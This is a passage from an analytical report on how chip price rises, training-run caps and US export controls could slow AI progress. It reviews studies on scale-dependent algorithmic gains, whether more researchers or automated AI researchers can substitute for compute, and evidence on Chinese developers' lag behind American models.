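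Leading companies have been able to pay for GPUs because their budgets have grown so quickly. A single doubling of GPU prices might only delay their experiments, but a university with a fixed budget would have to halve its experiments. To keep slowing the leading companies, a government would probably have to keep raising prices or reducing supply.

### Whether small-scale gains hold at large scale

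A cap can also make research less valuable without reducing the number of experiments, because some methods save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Researchers measure this saving as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if a new method reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the compute.

#### Gundlach and colleagues: from LSTMs to transformers

An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which methods were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy.

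Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network it replaced, although multiplying the gains from each change would give 21.7. Including published estimates for methods outside the experiments brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They then trained both types of network at several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute, but to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023:

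| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Methods that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two gains grow with scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because gains multiply. At a very small scale, 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have made training only 20 times more efficient over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give.

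The figure of 352 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments whose largest model was tiny compared with a commercial language model. A small error in the estimate of how quickly the gap between transformers and LSTMs grows becomes a large error at 2023 scale. Better settings for the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. But the transformer's advantage was already growing within the range the researchers tested, so the finding that it grows with scale is more reliable than the exact figure.

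Under a permanent cap on the size of training runs, laboratories would still benefit from methods that work equally well at every scale, but they could not get the larger gains that some methods give only in bigger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme model in which better algorithms stop raising an AI system's abilities once there isn't enough training compute to use them.

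#### Sanderson and colleagues: the same methods at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call a method compute-independent if it helps at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears in large models. They added different methods to small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured how quickly each model reached the accuracy of an unmodified one. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

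| Method | Expected type | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods were harmful in the smaller model and almost neutral in the larger one. A researcher who saw only the smaller model's results might have abandoned them. Sparse attention, which lets a model consider only some of the earlier words, may even have helped the larger model. The study reports a gain of 0.96 for it, but this may be a mistake, because the model ended with a better accuracy score than the unmodified one, which by the study's definition should have given a gain above 1.

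The supposedly independent methods also lost almost half their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues still count them as independent because they helped at both sizes. The study tested only two sizes, both very small, so the results can't show whether the gain would level off or disappear in a commercial model.

The table also leaves out the main benefit of FlashAttention. It cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320 by using the GPU's memory better, without reducing the amount of calculation. Methods like this would be especially valuable in a chip shortage, because a laboratory could do more with the GPUs it already had.

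Sanderson and colleagues used published results to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and less than 2 each for layer normalization and rotary embeddings. They conclude that hardware restrictions could slow progress but not stop it. Even if the world's compute stopped growing, researchers could still find methods that work at any scale.

#### The role of data

Neither study tested better training data. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested this at small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), comparing improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data seemed to matter more than better models, although they warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. A small-scale test would miss the benefits that Gundlach and colleagues found in larger models.

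If better data is a major source of progress, developers could still make progress under a training-run cap by improving their data. Barnett's examples suggest that only some of this research takes little compute. Researchers used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to test one method of removing duplicate text, but over 10^23 to test the use of high-quality data at the end of training.

### Whether researchers need large runs to find new methods

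The transformer is the best example of a method that became much more valuable at scale, yet its inventors used little compute. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original 2017 paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the inventors trained the models on a single machine with eight GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels, so researchers could notice its advantage without a giant training run.

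The research that found the better balance between model size and data, however, used a lot of compute. A 2020 rule had allotted too much compute to larger models and too little to data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models used to derive the rule. The 2022 Chinchilla study corrected it using about 10^23 FLOP by Barnett's estimate, about eight times the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for a notable model in 2023.

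The Chinchilla researchers spread this compute over many runs, so a cap on single runs might not have stopped them. Doubling the price of chips, however, would have doubled the cost of the whole study. johnswentworth used Chinchilla as an example of progress without more compute, but a commenter objected that the idea was simple and that compute made it possible to test. Barnett's figure is some evidence for that objection.

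Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's co-authors, puts more weight on large experiments in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He suggests that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, and that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm the most important ones. The transformer only partly fits this claim, since its inventors needed little compute to develop it, though others later showed how well it worked in much larger models.

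Josephson also reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that scientists may be able to predict large-scale results from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is enough to reveal many benefits of scale, and far more than most independent researchers can afford.

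An experiment that runs a hundred H100s for a month at 40% of their rated speed uses about 10^23 FLOP. That is at most a hundredth of the compute used in one of the largest training runs of 2025, so most proposed caps would probably allow it. But a price rise or shortage would make it harder to get a hundred GPUs for a month. Josephson's argument therefore supports restricting the supply of chips more than it supports capping large runs.

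In the basic model of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a company short of chips can largely make up for the shortage with more research staff or AI systems that do research. In a second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, so extra staff can't replace missing compute at all. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to settle which model is right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise calls the case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

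These studies also mostly concern the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, was worth as much as ten times more compute in that first stage. Barnett notes that later training stages have usually needed much less compute. If experiments on those stages also need less compute, a cap would affect them even less. This could change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

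Limiting research while letting compute grow could also fail. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past methods became more useful as training runs grew. Laboratories could therefore get more out of existing methods by using more compute. Barnett, who works at MIRI, recommends combining compute caps with other measures such as legal limits, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

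## How much slower AI progress would be with less compute

A restriction can cut compute once, or it can make compute grow more slowly from then on. Slower growth delays AI developers far more in the long run. Both calculations start from an estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months.

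### A single cut and slower growth

Suppose chip prices double overnight and AI companies keep to the budgets they had planned. Every later training run has half the compute it would have had, so a company reaches any given amount of compute 5.2 months late. The delay gets no longer after that, because compute grows at the old rate again from its lower level. If a restriction divides compute by k,

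delay in months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(5)

A tenfold cut in compute would delay AI progress by about 17 months. At a fixed budget, a 30% rise in GPU prices would delay it by two months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported a rise of that size in GPU rents in the first months of 2026.

If a restriction instead halves the growth rate, so that each doubling takes twice as long, compute grows 2.24-fold a year and companies fall another six months behind every year. The table starts from 1 unit of training compute.

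| Years after the restriction | No restriction | Compute halved once | Growth rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 125 | 62.5 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 625 | 312.5 | 25 |
| Delay after 4 years | none | 5.2 months | 2 years |

Prices would have to rise steeply to halve the growth rate of training compute on their own. By Epoch AI's estimates, the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Together these roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. If the price of chip performance stopped falling and budgets grew as before, companies would fall behind the current trend by only about three months each year. To halve the growth rate, a government would have to raise the price of compute by more than 50% every year, whereas it has been falling by about a third.

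Compute growth may slow even without restrictions. In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated OpenAI's spending and projected a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, then moved the date to around 2035 to allow for longer construction times. A single cut in compute causes a longer delay when compute is growing slowly. If compute grew 2.24-fold a year, halving it once would set it back 10.3 months.

These are delays in reaching a given amount of compute. Delays in reaching a given level of ability can be shorter, because better algorithms also help. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, whatever happens to compute. Compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency then grows 15-fold a year, so one halving of compute delays progress by only about three months, and halving the growth of compute slows progress by 30%. But if algorithmic progress slows along with compute, one halving of compute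 eventually delays progress by the full 5.2 months, and halving the growth of compute slows progress by half.

### A model of compute and time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithmic progress depends on compute. They measure AI ability by time horizon, a metric from METR, which tests AI systems. A system with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

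Their first equation says that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A helps exactly as much as doubling C. The second equation describes how quickly algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, λ (lambda) describes how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) describes how much harder it gets to find improvements after researchers have found the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

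growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If a laboratory stopped adding experimental compute, its algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of the laboratory's compute. Combining the equations gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

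The estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by 37%. If experimental compute also doubles and researchers have had time to find better algorithms, the time horizon lengthens by about 85%.

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives some support for the second equation. In chess programs and several kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, better algorithms and better hardware have contributed about equally to progress. This is easier to explain if researchers need compute to try out ideas, or if some ideas work only on fast hardware, than if algorithms improved mainly through pure theory. The article recommends accepting this conclusion only tentatively. Money and researchers also flowed into computing over the same decades and could have sped up both.

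#### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods and varied the compute. The researchers estimated most of the models' time horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models' time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

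If γ is constant, a graph of time horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, is a straight line. A single slope, with different starting levels for different model families and benchmarks, explained about 91% of the variation in 30 data points (R-squared of 0.906). The largest models did a little worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so the larger models had less data relative to their size. Adjusting for this raised R-squared to 0.949.

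The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families. It also tests only half of the model, because the algorithms within a family stay the same and the comparison therefore can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. The halving result also requires that dependence, and without it the slowdown would be closer to the 30% in the earlier calculation.

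#### The projected delays

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans, as the press reported them in September 2025. OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Compared with simply extending the old trend:

- AI systems reach a one-week time horizon about two years later.
- They reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.
- They reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, a stricter standard, seven years later.

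Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls after 2028. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due in 2032 would arrive four years late.

The delays are longer still if extra compute has diminishing returns. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve that assumes this, and it matched the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (an R-squared of 0.972). Using this curve increases the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The five-year difference comes from a small bend in the data for a few models, so the exact dates are unreliable.

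The forecast's inputs are also out of date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI expected its data-centre capacity to exceed 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. The forecast also assumed that time horizons double every seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. AI systems may therefore pass several of the milestones before a slowdown in 2028 could delay them.

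The faster trend is also evidence against the model, in which ability always grows in proportion to compute. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. But Epoch AI found no matching acceleration in compute. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in both 2024 and 2025.

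Training compute might have started growing faster without outsiders noticing, because AI companies have published little about it since early 2025. A simpler explanation is that reasoning was an unusually valuable new method. The model may still describe how compute affects progress on average, but one such discovery can outweigh a year or two of slower compute growth.

### Whether more researchers can replace compute

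Whitfill and colleagues at first left human researchers out of the model for simplicity, on the view that compute is the main limit on research. When they added researchers, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

That calculation appears to contain a mistake. It gives researchers a weight of two-thirds, but the source for that number, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), gives that weight to compute, because OpenAI spends about two-thirds of its research money on compute and the rest on staff. With the correct weights, and compute growing at the rate Ho and Whitfill use, the slowdown would be about 47%. The correction makes leaving out researchers look more reasonable.

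The paper also argues that hiring would probably slow whenever growth in compute does, since the same investors pay for both. That would be true if investment fell, but a restriction on GPUs would leave a laboratory with money it couldn't spend on chips, and it might hire more people instead.

An AI company would need many more staff to make up for slower growth in compute. In Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's compute grows about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. If the growth rate of compute halved, the staff would have to grow almost ninefold a year to keep algorithms improving at the same pace. Even then, the company's training runs would be smaller than planned.

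#### Two estimates from the same data

The ninefold figure assumes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one with the other, is exactly 1. If the elasticity were 0, extra researchers would be useless without extra compute, and if it were above 1, enough researchers could replace any amount of missing compute.

To see how much this matters, suppose compute and researchers start with equal weight. If a restriction leaves a share K of the original compute and the laboratory has L times as many researchers,

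research = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. (At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of K × L.) The value 0.83 in the table corresponds to an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and 2.58 is an estimate by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research after compute halves | Researchers needed to make up for it | Research after a tenfold cut | Researchers needed to make up for it |
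|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 1.6 times as many | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 71% | 2 times | 32% | 10 times |
| 0.83 | 70% | 2.2 times | 28% | 81 times |
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough | 10% | no number is enough |

The elasticity hardly matters under a mild restriction unless it is close to 0, but under a severe one it determines whether hiring could realistically make up for the lost compute.

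In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, and their alternative gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

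The estimates differ because the models measure compute differently. The basic model uses the number of calculations. The price of a calculation fell steeply over the period, while the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute rather than staff. When buyers spend a larger share of their money on something as it gets cheaper, they are using it to replace something else, so compute and researchers look like substitutes in this model.

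The alternative counts experiments near the size of the leading models. These became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper, because the leading models grew so quickly. If the price of a calculation halves while models come to need ten times as many, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. The price of these experiments was rising faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which they would do only if researchers couldn't replace the experiments.

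Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the evidence on individual methods is mixed. The data also have serious gaps. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In another estimate for OpenAI that year, experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Because Whitfill and Wu fixed the ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in their data. Training compute is also on both sides of the equation, which helps to explain why the alternative model fits almost perfectly (an R-squared of 0.982).

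The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, the estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold for compute and researchers to be substitutes. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49.

To get a better answer, Ho and Whitfill suggest an experiment that would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much each group discovers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper option, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

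### When AI systems do the research

A company can't hire nine times as many researchers every year, but it might be able to run nine times as many copies of an AI system that does research. Those copies need chips too. If each copy takes c units of compute to run, a company with K units set aside for them can run K/c copies, and it can run more if it finds ways to reduce c.

Automation can therefore make research more dependent on chips. If AI systems do all of a laboratory's research and a restriction halves its chips, it can run half as many experiments and half as many AI researchers, so its research falls to 50% of its previous level, whatever the elasticity of substitution. A laboratory with human researchers would keep about 70% in most rows of the table, because losing chips doesn't reduce its number of researchers.

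Companies already use a growing share of their chips this way. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Tom Cunningham and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They found no public data on how large that share is.

#### How far AI researchers could speed things up

Forethought asks what would happen if a laboratory had unlimited AI researchers and no extra compute for experiments. At an elasticity of 0.83, software would improve about 30 times as fast as it does today, and then lack of experiments would prevent any further acceleration. This limit is proportional to experimental compute, so a tenfold cut would lower it to about 3 times today's speed. In this extreme case, research would still be faster than it is now despite a very severe restriction. (Real AI researchers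 would also be scarce in a chip shortage, so the actual speed would be lower.)

The figure of 30 depends heavily on how much compute already limits research. It corresponds to giving compute and researchers roughly equal weight. The limit would be about 8 with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for compute, and over 200 with a weight of one-third.

AI systems can also improve research by choosing better experiments, which takes little extra compute. The forecasting model *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls this skill research taste. In the model, once AI systems can do all of a laboratory's programming, faster coding matters less and less because the laboratory can't run enough experiments to use the code. Better taste then becomes the main source of acceleration. In some simulations, AI systems go from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing people at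 almost everything within months. In others, progress dies down until the laboratory gets more compute.

#### Whether progress could sustain itself without more chips

Cunningham and colleagues calculate when AI progress would keep accelerating even if compute and human staff stopped growing. Better AI systems speed up research, and the research produces better AI systems. Progress accelerates if

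(return on research) × (research gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so the middle term has to be above 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

The actual figure is probably lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey, its engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain. They expect the figure to rise, but warn that both the data and the model are highly uncertain.

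Below 15%, limiting the growth of compute should still slow progress, partly by slowing the improvement of the AI systems that help with research. Above 15%, progress could speed up on a fixed stock of chips, so stopping the stock from growing might not slow it. A government would then have to reduce the stock or limit the research itself. However, a laboratory could cross the 15% line and then fall back below it, because each additional AI researcher is less useful when there are too few chips for experiments.

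A July 2026 result from METR suggests that AI agents run out of useful research ideas sooner than people do. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers compete. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computing. People continued to find improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The result for the agents comes from a single run, and later AI systems may do better.

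### What the models leave out

The models project past relationships forward, but laboratories would change their behaviour in a shortage.

Past algorithms may depend on large amounts of compute because laboratories expected to have it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in a long shortage, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university groups already do. The Chinese companies under export controls are the closest real example. If such methods exist, the models overestimate the slowdown. But some of these savings are limited. If a laboratory's software gets 50% of the performance its chips are capable of, better software can at most double it, which would offset only one doubling of chip prices.

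A laboratory short of chips can protect its largest training runs by moving chips from other uses. If final training runs take only 10% of its research compute, it could make them up to ten times as large by giving up experiments. That would cover about 17 months of growth at the usual rate of fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that companies could sustain that rate for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute. New models would arrive on schedule at first, but running fewer experiments would later lead to fewer new methods. A laboratory could also take chips from its paying users, but it would then have less revenue to buy more.

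**Longer training runs.** With half the chips, a company can train the same model in twice the time. A three-month run would take six months, so the model would be three months late instead of 5.2 months late. Companies have already done much of the lengthening that makes sense. Epoch AI found that training runs had been getting 1.4 times as long each year and expected them to reach about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, it usually makes more sense to wait for better chips and methods.

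The 5.2-month figure assumes that companies don't spend more when prices double. If their elasticity of demand is e, meaning that a 1% price rise reduces their purchases by e%, the delay is e × 5.2 months. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, companies would buy 29% fewer chips, spend about 41% more and be delayed by only 2.6 months. Larger budgets can offset a tax this way, but under a production cap a company can only outbid other buyers for the same chips.

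Leading AI companies could get more compute by outbidding other users, because they use a fairly small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and other uses.

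A cut in world supply could therefore fall mostly on other users for a while. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's stock triples. They would use about 80% of the stock within five years. If a restriction halved the growth rate of the world's stock, they could keep quadrupling their compute for just under two years before they needed every AI chip in the world. If production stopped completely and no chips wore out, they could do so for about 14 months.

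They would have to slow down well before then, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's compute and want it for their own products, and many other chips are under long contracts. But for the first year or so, a production limit might slow the leading companies much less than it slowed everyone else.

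## What happened to Chinese AI developers under the controls

Chinese AI developers have had limited access to advanced chips since October 2022, so they are the closest available real test of how a shortage affects AI progress. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Pak for *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (2026) that Washington's goal, though complicated, was to slow China's ability to develop AI.

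The shortage was only partial. Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips, rent better ones abroad and smuggle others. Chinese developers could also learn from the new models that American companies kept releasing.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Researchers usually measure the gap as the number of months since the best American models were about as good as the best Chinese models are now. Epoch AI has compared the two countries directly, while other studies compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The two comparisons are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

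The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills and reports results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, combines several kinds of ability in its evaluation.

| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
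|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | April 2026 | about 8 months | Digital Watch |
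| Open and closed models, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

The longest gap between US and Chinese models was 14 months, and it ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. As of late 2025, no Chinese model had beaten o3, which OpenAI released that April.

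Epoch AI's four-month figure for 2026 comes from a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Open models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the recent American pace of 14 points a year. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may still be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and American companies don't always release their best models.

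AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In longer attacks on simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that its results don't apply to other abilities.

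In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The ranking is by Arena, a company that asks people to choose between models' answers. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI tested K3 on breaking into software, it was far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2. CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's hacking ability is less certain than its others because it comes from one benchmark with 41 tasks.

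The gap can look smaller as a percentage than it does in months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best Chinese models 2.7% behind the best American ones. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scored about 5% higher than GPT-5, though OpenAI released it more than eight months later.

The gap is clearly shorter than in May 2024, but the evidence for 2026 is mixed. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly. Part of that widening might come from the choice of models, since the earlier period included strong American open models such as Meta's Llama. The lag in months also depends on the date of the comparison, because it grows every day until the next Chinese release and then drops. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria said that the United States had been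 pulling further ahead in the months before K3.

### Signs that developers lacked compute

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-4.7 in December 2025 and soon had more users than its servers could handle. According to an Asia Society commentary, the company capped daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier number. The commentary also mentions frequent service problems at DeepSeek. It argues for keeping the controls, so its author had a reason to emphasise these problems.

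Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after it released K3. In October it apologised for limiting use of an updated version, according to *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times.

These limits alone don't show that export controls caused the shortage, because any developer with a popular product can run short of computing power. Anthropic also restricted the use of its models at peak hours in 2026, although it could legally use Nvidia's best chips.

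DeepSeek's limits on its chatbot are better evidence that a shortage affected research. The company has limited the chatbot to shorter documents since mid-November 2026, and people familiar with the company told the Journal that it was moving compute from users to training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked compute. They have first-hand knowledge, but engineers almost always want more chips, and the article gives no estimate of how much time they lost.

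#### Late models

Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, attributes the delay to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The report says the new American rule on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027.

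Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025, and on that schedule its next flagship, Kimi K4, would be due in January 2027. If Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects the next model to take 12 months or more, so K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Most other Chinese developers rely less on rented chips abroad and might lose less time.

Both accounts come from unnamed people. Someone close to Moonshot might want to get the company more domestic chips from Beijing, or to blame Washington for a delay that had other causes. But Moonshot is acting as if the threat is real. The Business Times reports that it has been trying to rent more compute in Europe, although the American rule applies there too.

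#### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

Both men were speaking to investors, and an American rule is a convenient explanation for slow progress or lower spending. Alibaba also designs its own chips, which become more valuable when Nvidia's are scarce. But executives don't usually like to tell shareholders that products will be late. Their statements were forecasts, made two or three days after BIS announced the rule. Alibaba had released its flagship Qwen4-Max that week.

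### ChinaTalk's estimate of a six-month delay

ChinaTalk estimates that the November rule adds about six months to the United States' lead in compute. By this it means that Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute about six months later than they would have without the rule.

The model counts chips in China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but only in clusters of more than 2,000, since smaller clusters are of little use for training leading models. According to ChinaTalk, each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops will delay Chinese companies by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to stopping roughly half of the rented compute.

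ChinaTalk's figures imply a delay of about 11 or 12 months if the rule stopped all renting. The earlier formula for a one-time cut in compute gives a rough check, using China's own growth rate instead of fivefold growth. Chinese companies rent about a third of the compute they can use for leading models, so losing all the rented compute would divide their total by 1.5. The delay would be seven months if that total normally doubles every year, or 12 months if it grows by 50% a year. ChinaTalk's estimate is therefore plausible if Chinese compute grows slowly, or if the rented share would have risen by 2028.

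#### Enforcement

Uncertainty about how much rented compute the rule will stop accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. This depends on how much of the compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves and how many chips reach Chinese users anyway. In a simple version,

share stopped = share covered × (1 − share licensed) × (1 − share leaking)

Suppose, for illustration, that the rule covers 95% of the rented compute, BIS licenses 20% of that, and 30% of the rest leaks. The rule then stops 53% of the rented compute, which causes a delay of about six months. If BIS licenses half instead, the rule stops only 33%, and the delay is under four months.

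ChinaTalk believes the rule covers nearly all the rented compute it can identify, but the exemption for recommendation systems could let much of that compute through if BIS interprets the exemption broadly. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies are also looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that would rent to local firms with no obvious Chinese owner. They would struggle to find large enough clusters this way.

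The estimate could also be too low because it leaves out the part of the rule that stops TSMC and Samsung from making some chips for Chinese designers.

#### From compute to better models

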